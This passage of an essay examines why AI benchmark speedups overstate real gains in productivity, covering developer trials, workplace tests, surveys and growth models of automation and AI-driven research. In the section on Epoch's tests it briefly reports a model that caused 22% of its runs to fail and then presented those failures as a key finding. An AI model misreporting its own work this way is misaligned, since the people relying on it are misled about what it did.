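A programmer who gives a task to an AI model first has to explain what the program should do, and someone has to check and correct the code afterwards. These steps correspond to the work of SAM100's tender and finishing mason. The other causes of the gap also have counterparts in office work.

| On a building site | In software and office work |
|---|---|
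| Loading the machine and finishing what it leaves | Specifying the task, then checking and correcting the result |
| A straight test wall with the blocks stacked ready | A benchmark problem with a clear goal and all the information supplied |
| Waiting for the trade ahead | Waiting for access, data or an answer from a colleague |
| Trades that the robot never touches | Meetings, review and approval |
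| A slow crew or an older robot as the baseline | A person new to the material, or an older model |

OpenAI's advertising for its GPT-6 Astra model is an example of the last row. OpenAI says Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, and takes 47% less time per task. In a simulation, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for an earlier OpenAI model, a speedup of 1.9. Because the baseline is another model, an office manager can't tell from this how much staff time Astra would save.

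### Specifying, checking and correcting

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human part of AI-assisted work into specifying the task, breaking it into pieces, checking the output and correcting mistakes. In Liang's model, this part grows in proportion to the size of the job, so it limits the gain as a bottleneck task does in Amdahl's law. Liang chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them.

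Suppose a task takes a person one hour by hand. With AI, the person spends a fraction *a* of an hour specifying the task and checking the result. The model takes no time, and a share *q* of its results are usable. The person redoes the rest by hand.

speedup = 1 / (a + (1 − q))

| Time to specify and check (a) | 60% of results usable | 90% usable | 99% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2.0 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
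| 18 minutes | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 30 minutes | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

These speedups assume the model works instantly, so a faster model would not improve them. If a is larger than q, the person would finish sooner without AI. The formula understates the speedup when someone can fix a flawed draft faster than they could start again, and overstates it when they miss mistakes.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. To keep an 80% chance of no mistakes between checks, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, the formula in Liang's paper requires a check only every 223 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth cuts the checking to a tenth. This seems to contradict Liang's claim that checks become less frequent only slowly as models improve.

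### METR's trials with programmers

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the 2025 trial, 16 developers listed 246 tasks, mostly an hour or two long, from projects they already worked on. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for and compared the completion times.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, a speedup factor of 1.3. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, a factor of 1.25. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a factor of 0.84.

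These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they were already very fast without AI. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. With AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting and reviewing.

The trial may have made AI look worse than it was at the time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant says they kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. They also left out large open-ended tasks, where the speedup might have been larger, and warned that citing the result three months later would be a mistake.

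METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, a 1.2x speedup, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out AI having had no effect.

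METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

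A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks to a trial that take two hours each, with or without AI, and holds back one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial would show no speedup, but AI cuts the whole list from 38 hours to 20, a 1.9x speedup. The true gain would be smaller if the developer would not have done the tenth task without AI.

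Timing tasks also became harder because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by itself, was running. A task that takes two hours from start to finish might need only 30 minutes of a person's attention. LUMI's two workers raised the same problem.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing work by giving equal weight to the observed results and to guesses about the missing ones, which yields a speedup of about 20%. The guesses are deliberately high. METR concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially, but doesn't say by how much.

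METR is considering a design that would give every developer the same task. This would prevent developers from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but the researchers would be choosing the work, as a robot maker does when it builds a test wall.

Two trials of GitHub Copilot, from when it mainly suggested the next lines of code, show how much that choice can matter. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server from scratch. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a 2.3-fold speedup. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, ran experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, though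 the estimate is imprecise.

The gain at work was therefore much smaller than in the exercise, and METR's experts gained even less. The experiments also used different measures, since Cui and colleagues counted finished pieces of code, which vary in size, instead of timing individual tasks. They found larger gains among less experienced developers, which fits METR's result for people who knew their code well.

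### Work that someone would accept

Trials that measure completion times require a person to use the AI. In other tests, a model does the whole job and is scored on whether anyone would accept the result.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got one attempt, with no help, and had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get.

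Epoch staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Every result would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to read easily.

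A score of 65% does not mean AI could save 65% of working time. Hong and colleagues note that models may meet the easier requirements, such as proposing research directions, and miss the harder ones, such as turning a direction into a workable experiment. However, the test is stricter than ordinary office work, where a manager can send a draft back with comments.

By November newer models were available, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre.

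In software, a common test is whether a project's maintainers, the people in charge of it, would merge a change, meaning accept it into the project. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around this test. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spent over 40 hours on each and defined what they would merge. Under the scoring described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each solution earns points for meeting weighted criteria but scores zero if it fails any essential one.

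Scores on FrontierCode 1.1 are much lower than on benchmarks that only run automatic tests. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) lists July scores for Claude Opus 4.8 of 46.5% on FrontierCode 1.1 and 86.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model works through a computer's command line. Some of the difference may come from harder tasks, not just stricter grading.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the benchmark harder in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the score of Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between the two models was 4.6 percentage points on the smaller tasks and 21.6 on the larger ones. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

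These scores are not merge rates. A solution that passes every essential criterion can still lose points elsewhere, so Opus 5.5 must have met all the essential criteria on at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably on more.

The figure is lower for freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

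### Short tasks and long ones

Forecasters often describe a model by the longest task it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) popularised the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The paper estimated that the best models then available had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Models have since far exceeded 110 minutes.

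In that work, success fell steeply as tasks got longer, so a model that struggled with two-hour tasks would do well on ten-minute ones. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a much flatter curve across ordinary jobs. They took tasks from the standard US list of occupations, gave examples of them to more than 40 models, and collected over 17,000 ratings from people who had done that kind of work. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it, with 7 or more meaning it was usable without edits.

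The table gives the success rates implied by their fitted curves, for all models together.

| Time the task takes a person | Minimally sufficient | At least average quality | Superior quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69% | 58% | 31% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 10 hours | 56% | 45% | 23% |

Success rates fall by only 13 percentage points when a task is 60 times as long. In most job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of length. The type of work mattered more, with average success ranging from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the parts of those jobs that involve text).

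If the curve is steep, a firm can hand over every task below a certain length and stop checking them. If it is flat, short tasks fail almost as often as long ones, so someone has to check every task. By the formula above, a 63% success rate on a one-hour task, with six minutes of specifying and checking, gives a speedup of about 2.1, even if the model works instantly. If a manager insists on superior quality, the speedup is only 1.2.

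Both results may be right. The time horizon came from software and research problems with clear answers, while Mertens and colleagues looked at office work with many acceptable answers. They also selected tasks that GPT-4 judged AI could speed up by at least 10%, so the success rates don't apply to whole jobs. The raters were imagining how a manager would react, and a real manager might be stricter.

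The newest models in the study date from 2025, and success rates were rising by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. If that continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to produce minimally sufficient answers to most text tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, with near-perfect reliability taking several years longer. They consider this a fast scenario because it assumes progress will not slow. At a 90% success rate, the same six minutes of human work would give a fivefold speedup.

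### What workers and firms save

Surveys of workers measure something closer to the whole job, and they find small savings. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that American workers who used generative AI in November 2024 said it saved them 5.4% of their hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers from late 2023 and 2024 to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed well suited to AI chatbots. Users reported saving about 3% of their time. The records showed no effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 1%.

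A 3% saving is compatible with a large headline speedup. If a chatbot cuts the time for a task by 80%, as Anthropic estimated for Claude, then workers who save 3% overall are using it on tasks that used to take less than 4% of their week, or about an hour and a half. Most of the gap then comes from workers using the chatbot for only a small part of their job. Mollick (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

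Self-reported time savings are also unreliable. The developers in METR's study felt faster while working more slowly. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, noting that people struggle to answer complex numerical questions accurately. In its 2026 survey, METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work.

A task speedup can overstate the value gained because people take on less important work when it takes less time. Suppose a dashboard would take a developer five hours to build by hand but is worth only two hours of their time, so nobody builds it. With AI it takes one hour. The headline speedup is fivefold and the apparent saving is four hours, but the firm gains only one hour's worth of value. Some of METR's participants said they chose different tasks when they had AI agents.

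Anthropic's estimates from Claude conversations don't rely on workers' memories, but Claude supplied the times itself, and nobody timed the same tasks done by hand. Anthropic's January 2026 correction treats a failed task as saving no time, but it leaves out the time spent on the failed attempt. Suppose Claude cuts tasks from 90 minutes to 18, but a third of them fail and the worker redoes those by hand. Multiplying the time saved by the success rate gives an average of 42 minutes per task, while including the failed attempts gives 48. The speedup is then about 1.9 times, compared with five times before any correction. It would be larger if the worker could salvage part of the failed work.

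Time saved on one person's task may also be lost before the firm benefits. Code usually has to pass a colleague's review, and the queueing formula for machines applies to reviewers too. If a team's reviewers are busy for half of their review time and AI increases the amount of code by 80%, they will be busy for 90% of that time. The average wait for a review then rises ninefold, so features may reach customers later even though the programmers finish sooner.

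Anthropic's own programmers have had to deal with this. Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of automated review overnight. The reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. The team says nobody needs to keep the whole program in their head, but other programmers dispute this or are still testing it.

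### Where software differs from robots

That overnight review would have no equivalent on a building site, where a robot can't finish its own mortar joints fifty times overnight without the masons. AI models can run tests on their own code, and a proof checker can confirm a mathematical result without a person reading it. In Liang's terms, such checks remove much of the work of verification but leave the work of explaining what is wanted. The checks are also weakest where the task needs judgement. Astra failed to detect that its own setting had caused the missing answers, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

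Idle time hardly matters for software either. A contractor pays rent on Jaibot or TyBot even when the robot is idle, whereas an AI model usually costs money only while it is working. A firm can therefore let agents wait for answers, or run them slowly overnight, without losing much. It does need to make good use of the time of the people who instruct and check them.

Running extra copies of an AI model costs little, so a firm can also ask for several attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three will succeed about 94% of the time. However, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the firm still has to identify a good attempt. An automatic test can do that for a program, but for a strategy document a manager would have to read three drafts instead of one.

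AI software needs passwords, permissions and background knowledge to do office work. Epoch had to set up an account and a workspace for each model, which is a small version of the integration work around a factory robot. In the merger example from Barres and colleagues, the employee who had to find the official start dates would have the same trouble getting an AI agent access to confidential files. Once one firm has solved such a problem in a standard program, though, others can copy the solution far more cheaply than they could copy a robot cell.

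The largest difference is that AI software is improving faster than construction robots. Hadrian X took three years to become 30% to 60% faster on real houses. The best score on FrontierCode 1.1 rose from 46.5% in July 2026 to 54.6% in October, and Claude's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports.

Several of the results above are therefore out of date. METR measured its slowdown with early-2025 models and says it no longer describes what programmers can expect. The Copilot trials tested a tool that suggested code instead of writing whole programs, and the Danish and American surveys ended before agents were in wide use. The models that Mertens and colleagues tested are at least a year old. All of these results probably understate what current models can do on a task. They are less misleading about meetings, approvals and other work that models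 have not taken over, because better models don't automatically shorten that work.

Steady improvement can also produce sudden time savings. While someone still has to read every result, a rise in quality from 80% to 90% mostly means fewer corrections. Once the results are reliable enough that nobody checks them, the task takes almost no human time. This has begun to happen with one of Epoch's tasks. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

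## From tasks to the whole economy

A forecaster who knows how much time AI really saves on each task still has to work out how much the savings add to national output. If the savings are small, the forecaster can weight each one by how much the economy spends on that task and add them up. If some tasks become ten or a hundred times faster, the answer also depends on how easily people can use more of the fast tasks' output in place of the slow tasks' output. Economists who expect modest growth from AI and researchers who expect explosive growth disagree mainly about how far this substitution can go and how soon machines will take over the slow tasks.

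### Hulten's theorem and a small forecast

Hulten's theorem, which Anthropic's researchers used, reduces the calculation to one multiplication:

gain in TFP ≈ the tasks' share of GDP × the cost saving on them

Suppose a country spends 5% of its GDP on bookkeeping, and new software makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The country can keep the same books and free about 1% of its labour and capital for other work, so its total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1%.

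In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) used the theorem to forecast AI's effect over ten years. Tasks that AI could do or speed up considerably make up 19.9% of the economy, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within the decade. In trials, AI had cut the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

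19.9% × 23% ≈ 4.6% of GDP affected

27% × 53.5% ≈ 14.4% saved on the affected tasks

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% gain in TFP

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1% a year. He then lowered the figure to 0.53%, because the trials had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Other work, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, depends more on context, so he expects smaller savings there.

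Most of these inputs are dated. The 19.9% comes from 2023 ratings of what language models could do. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom-built system, but one general model now does many kinds of office work. The 27% averages two trials of early AI tools, one in writing and one in customer support. If all the exposed tasks were worth automating, the forecast would be 2.9%. If AI also halved the labour cost of those tasks, it would be 5.3%, which is eight times the original forecast but only about 0.5% a year.

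The survey by Bick and colleagues suggests that Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% TFP gain over the decade was too low even for older tools. Workers reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all working hours. Multiplied by labour's 57% share of costs, that is already a TFP gain of 0.8%. But this holds only if the workers remembered correctly and put the saved time to use, and the Danish records showed no sign of an effect on pay or hours.

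Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate (cited in Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). Both estimates count savings on tasks, so the difference shows how much the result depends on the inputs.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small savings. Suppose AI does a task that makes up 10% of all work, and does it five times faster. A forecaster who uses the 80% time saving gets a gain of 8%, while one who uses the natural logarithm of five, as Anthropic first did, gets about 17%. The lower figure is nearly right if people need the tasks' outputs in fixed proportions, and the higher one if they readily use more of whatever gets cheaper.

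### Fast tasks and slow tasks

Economists measure this readiness with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one task's output becomes 1% cheaper relative to another's, people use σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

For an economy in which workers can move freely between tasks, output is:

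output = (a₁ × A₁^(σ − 1) + a₂ × A₂^(σ − 1) + …)^(1/(σ − 1))

Here a is the share of working time a task took before any speedup, and A is how many times faster the task has become. At the start, every A is 1 and so is output.

The table shows what happens when two tasks each take half of all working time and one of them becomes faster.

| σ | Share of time spent on the fast task afterwards | Output if the task is 10 times faster | Output if it takes no time |
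|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 17% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 | 4 |
| Close to 1 | 50% | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 91% | 5.5 | No limit |

At σ = 0, people need the two outputs in fixed proportions, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 2, they switch to the cheaper output so readily that nearly all workers end up producing it. When σ is below one, workers move towards the task that machines have improved least, so that task takes up a growing share of working time.

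The last column shows that complements put a ceiling on output. If a is the share of work that machines do instantly, the ceiling is:

ceiling = (1 / (1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

If half of all work is automated and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold, however good the machines become. If 90% of work is automated at the same σ, the limit is a hundredfold.

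### The case that weak links slow growth

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti built a model of this kind and fitted it to American data. In the model, either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper, and σ is 0.3. A firm automates a task as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

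By one estimate, if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines went on improving, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Improving machines at tasks they already do soon adds very little, which is why a faster bricklaying robot hardly affects the price of a house. Growth continued because machines kept taking over more tasks.

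Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over by each date. They call this measurement "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the data show only that machines improved at least 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of at least 3.6.

They estimate that producing unlimited amounts of software, which accounts for about 2% of US GDP, would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3. If AI instead did all the cognitive work that a remote worker could do from a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only about 18% with σ at 0.3.

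However, the 18% leaves out what the former office workers could produce elsewhere. The calculation holds output in the other two-thirds of the economy fixed, but output there would rise if those workers moved into it. The substitution formula gives the result if they all moved and had the equipment they needed.

| σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
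| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The last column is an upper limit, because two-thirds of the economy can't absorb so many people without more buildings, vehicles and tools, and retraining accountants as electricians would take years. But a forecaster looking 20 years ahead should expect a good deal of movement between jobs, and at σ = 0.3 the gain is about 80% in the last column instead of 20%.

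Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises slowly, to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model, such as an energy shortage, stopped it.

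In both cases, long-run growth depends on the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3% of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year. In research, for example, computers invert matrices (large grids of numbers) extremely fast, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

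In the journal version of *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for 150 years. In his account, weak links delay the large gains because machines must first take over the vast majority of tasks.

### Evidence on σ

Nobody has measured σ for the tasks that AI is taking over, so economists infer it from other evidence. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of 0.3 between capital and labour, and they also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than the capital-labour elasticity, because firms can respond to expensive labour by changing which tasks machines do, as well as by using more of the machines' output.

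Computers provide a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If people could easily use computing in place of other things, they would spend a growing share of income on it. The share of US business income paid to owners of computers rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than people's use of it grew, as one would expect if σ is below one.

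Their historical figures also favour a low σ. If σ were 0.5, the figures would mean that everything except automation had made American business at least 0.9% less productive each year since 1950, which is hard to believe. But this argument relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines had taken over, and if automation was slower than those estimates, a higher σ would fit.

Other modellers use higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that models of growth from AI usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Epoch AI uses 0.61 in its model and considers values up to 0.83. The elasticity also probably rises over time, because people redesign their work around whatever has become cheap, as factory owners eventually did with electricity. The evidence therefore supports a value below one, but not an estimate as precise as 0.3.

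### Whether people keep the last tasks

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), as described in Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), considers an economy in which AI can do all bottleneck work, given enough computing power. Bottleneck work is work without which output can't grow indefinitely. In this economy, a person earns no more than it would cost to run the computers that could do the same work. Computing power keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero. This can happen without wages falling, because the rest of the economy can outgrow them.

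Bara objects that physical work may be much harder to automate than thinking. Tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, take computers far more calculation than mathematics does, which is known as Moravec's paradox. If machines can never do some essential physical tasks, the people who do them keep a share of income. Construction robots offer some support for this view because most still need people to feed them materials and finish their work.

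In Bara's illustration, thinking and physical work each account for half of output, and physical work takes ten million times as much computing to replace. AI takes over thinking after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The dates depend mostly on the assumption that computing power grows by 22% a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that pace, AI would take over physical work after about 15 years, although chip capacity can't grow that fast for long without taking up an enormous share of the economy.

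Permanent physical bottlenecks also don't imply slow growth in Bara's model, because it sets σ to one, so more thinking can always make up for scarce physical work. If computing power grows about 20% a year and the number of workers stays fixed, output still grows about 10% a year. Bara's argument is therefore mainly about who receives the income. It implies slow growth only if σ is below one, as Jones and Tonetti assume.

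Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to be the last bottleneck. The cost of having AI do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of having a person verify the result falls little, because people can read and judge only so fast. Firms would then have a growing amount of AI work that they could not afford to check but would be strongly tempted to use. Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to do the checking, since it may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work.

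### The case for explosive growth

If machines could do every task, including building more machines, labour would no longer limit output. In the figures Jones and Tonetti use, an economy today invests about 20% of its output in buildings and equipment. This stock is worth about 2.5 years of output, and about 5% of it wears out each year, so it grows by 8% a year before wear and 3% after. If machines did all the work and became ten times as productive, the same 20% would buy ten times as many machines, and the stock would grow by 75% a year after wear. Output would grow at least as fast.

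Growth that fast could not last long, because mines, power plants and factories take time to build, and some inputs, such as land, can't grow at all. Full automation is a reason to expect very fast growth for some period, but it isn't enough to forecast a particular rate.

Growth could also be fast well before machines do everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, as long as labour's share of income stays steady, output per worker grows by roughly:

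growth ≈ rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / (1 − σ)

By their estimates, people did 67% of tasks in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share halved about every 40 years. At σ = 0.3, that implies growth of about 2.5% a year, close to the actual rate. For growth of 10% a year, the human share would have to halve about every ten years, and for 30% a year, in under four years. Growth forecasts therefore depend as much on the expected speed of automation as on σ.

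In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Growth reached 13% in the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, as it stood by then. Bayesian Investor attributes the difference to automation happening earlier than Jones considers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also uses the paper as an example of the divide between economists and AI optimists. Coey says the paper's baseline forecast put output only 4% higher by 2040, while leaders of AI companies expect large effects within years.

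Those who expect explosive growth have a good reply to the historical argument. Each past machine did a narrow range of tasks, and people had to invent new machines to automate others. A general AI model can take on many tasks at once, so the human share could shrink much faster than it did after 1950.

Jones and Tonetti can answer that firms still have to reorganise their work around such a model, and that the last tasks left are likely to be the hardest. Electricity and computers were also general technologies, and American growth stayed near its 2% average as they spread. Their answer is weaker if AI also speeds up the invention of the missing machines, which is why much of the argument is about research.

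### AI that does AI research

Progress in AI depends on researchers finding better algorithms, and each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. To keep progress steady, companies have had to hire more researchers and buy more computing power. If AI systems could do the research, improving them would add to the research workforce, and progress could speed up without more people or chips. Tadepalli calls this a software-driven intelligence explosion.

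In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks that complement one another. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, the human-only tasks set a ceiling on total research, given by the same formula as the ceiling on output above. Even if AI can do nearly every task, total research can't exceed what the human and AI researchers could do together.

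Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and σ is 0.61. The tasks only humans can do would then limit research to about 370 times its current speed. But if the company's chips can run only enough AI researchers to do the work of nine people for each human on staff, research can go at most ten times faster. Computing power is the tighter limit here, and if the number of chips stays fixed, only more efficient AI could raise it.

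For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of all the research done so far has to at least double both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates that a doubling makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough, and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs over their plausible ranges. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, and only the condition on human tasks failed in 7%.

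In these simulations, weak links matter less than they do for Jones and Tonetti. Uncertainty about σ accounts for about 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while uncertainty about efficiency accounts for 45%. With Tadepalli's central estimates, the condition on human tasks would hold even at σ = 0, because people's share of the work shrinks so quickly.

This depends on how Tadepalli measures that share. METR's time horizon for the best models, the length of task they complete half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and no task longer than it, which implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But length is only one thing that makes a task hard. Under this assumption, a ten-minute task that needs a colleague's permission counts as automated, and Mertens and colleagues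 found that in ordinary office work, length made little difference to whether AI succeeded. If even a small part of AI research always needs humans, the limit on how much AI can speed it up stops rising and the acceleration ends.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises a paper by Tom Davidson and others that reaches a similar condition for the whole economy: growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided task automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation either, but its human-only share keeps shrinking towards zero, while in Jones and Tonetti's pessimistic case the share stops at 3%. These two futures are very hard to tell apart using data collected while the share is still large.

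### How close AI research is to accelerating by itself

Cunningham and colleagues test for the same kind of acceleration with a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later Claude model made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% a point, so AI research was not yet accelerating by itself. A rate of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

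The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But they expect the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

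Computing power for experiments could be the main bottleneck. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the final training of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training runs. If AI researchers propose ten times as many experiments, the company still needs the chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing was inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves this bottleneck out, so its 49% may be too high. But the model also keeps the number of chips fixed, which lowers its estimate, because better AI brings in revenue to buy more chips.

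AI may also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI research makes one of them ten times more efficient. Training as a whole then becomes only 1.8 times more efficient, by the same arithmetic as for the two tasks above. Progress would spurt and then slow until AI could improve the other process too.

Even a lasting acceleration might do little for GDP at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. A computer can quickly check improvements to algorithms, as it can much of mathematics and programming, so AI may become superhuman at this work sooner than at caring for patients or managing a building site. A forecaster could then see rapid progress on benchmarks and in AI companies for several years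 before it appeared in national growth. Cunningham and colleagues think the faster research might also produce AI that learns new kinds of work from little experience, which would shorten the delay.

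## How to discount a benchmark speedup in a growth forecast

A growth model needs a speedup figure for each task that AI accelerates, and benchmark figures are usually too high. It is better to estimate the effect of each cause of this overstatement separately than to divide every headline speedup by a standard factor. A standard factor is quicker to apply, but it would be wrong for most tasks and would go out of date as the technology and the work around it changed.

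### Seven steps

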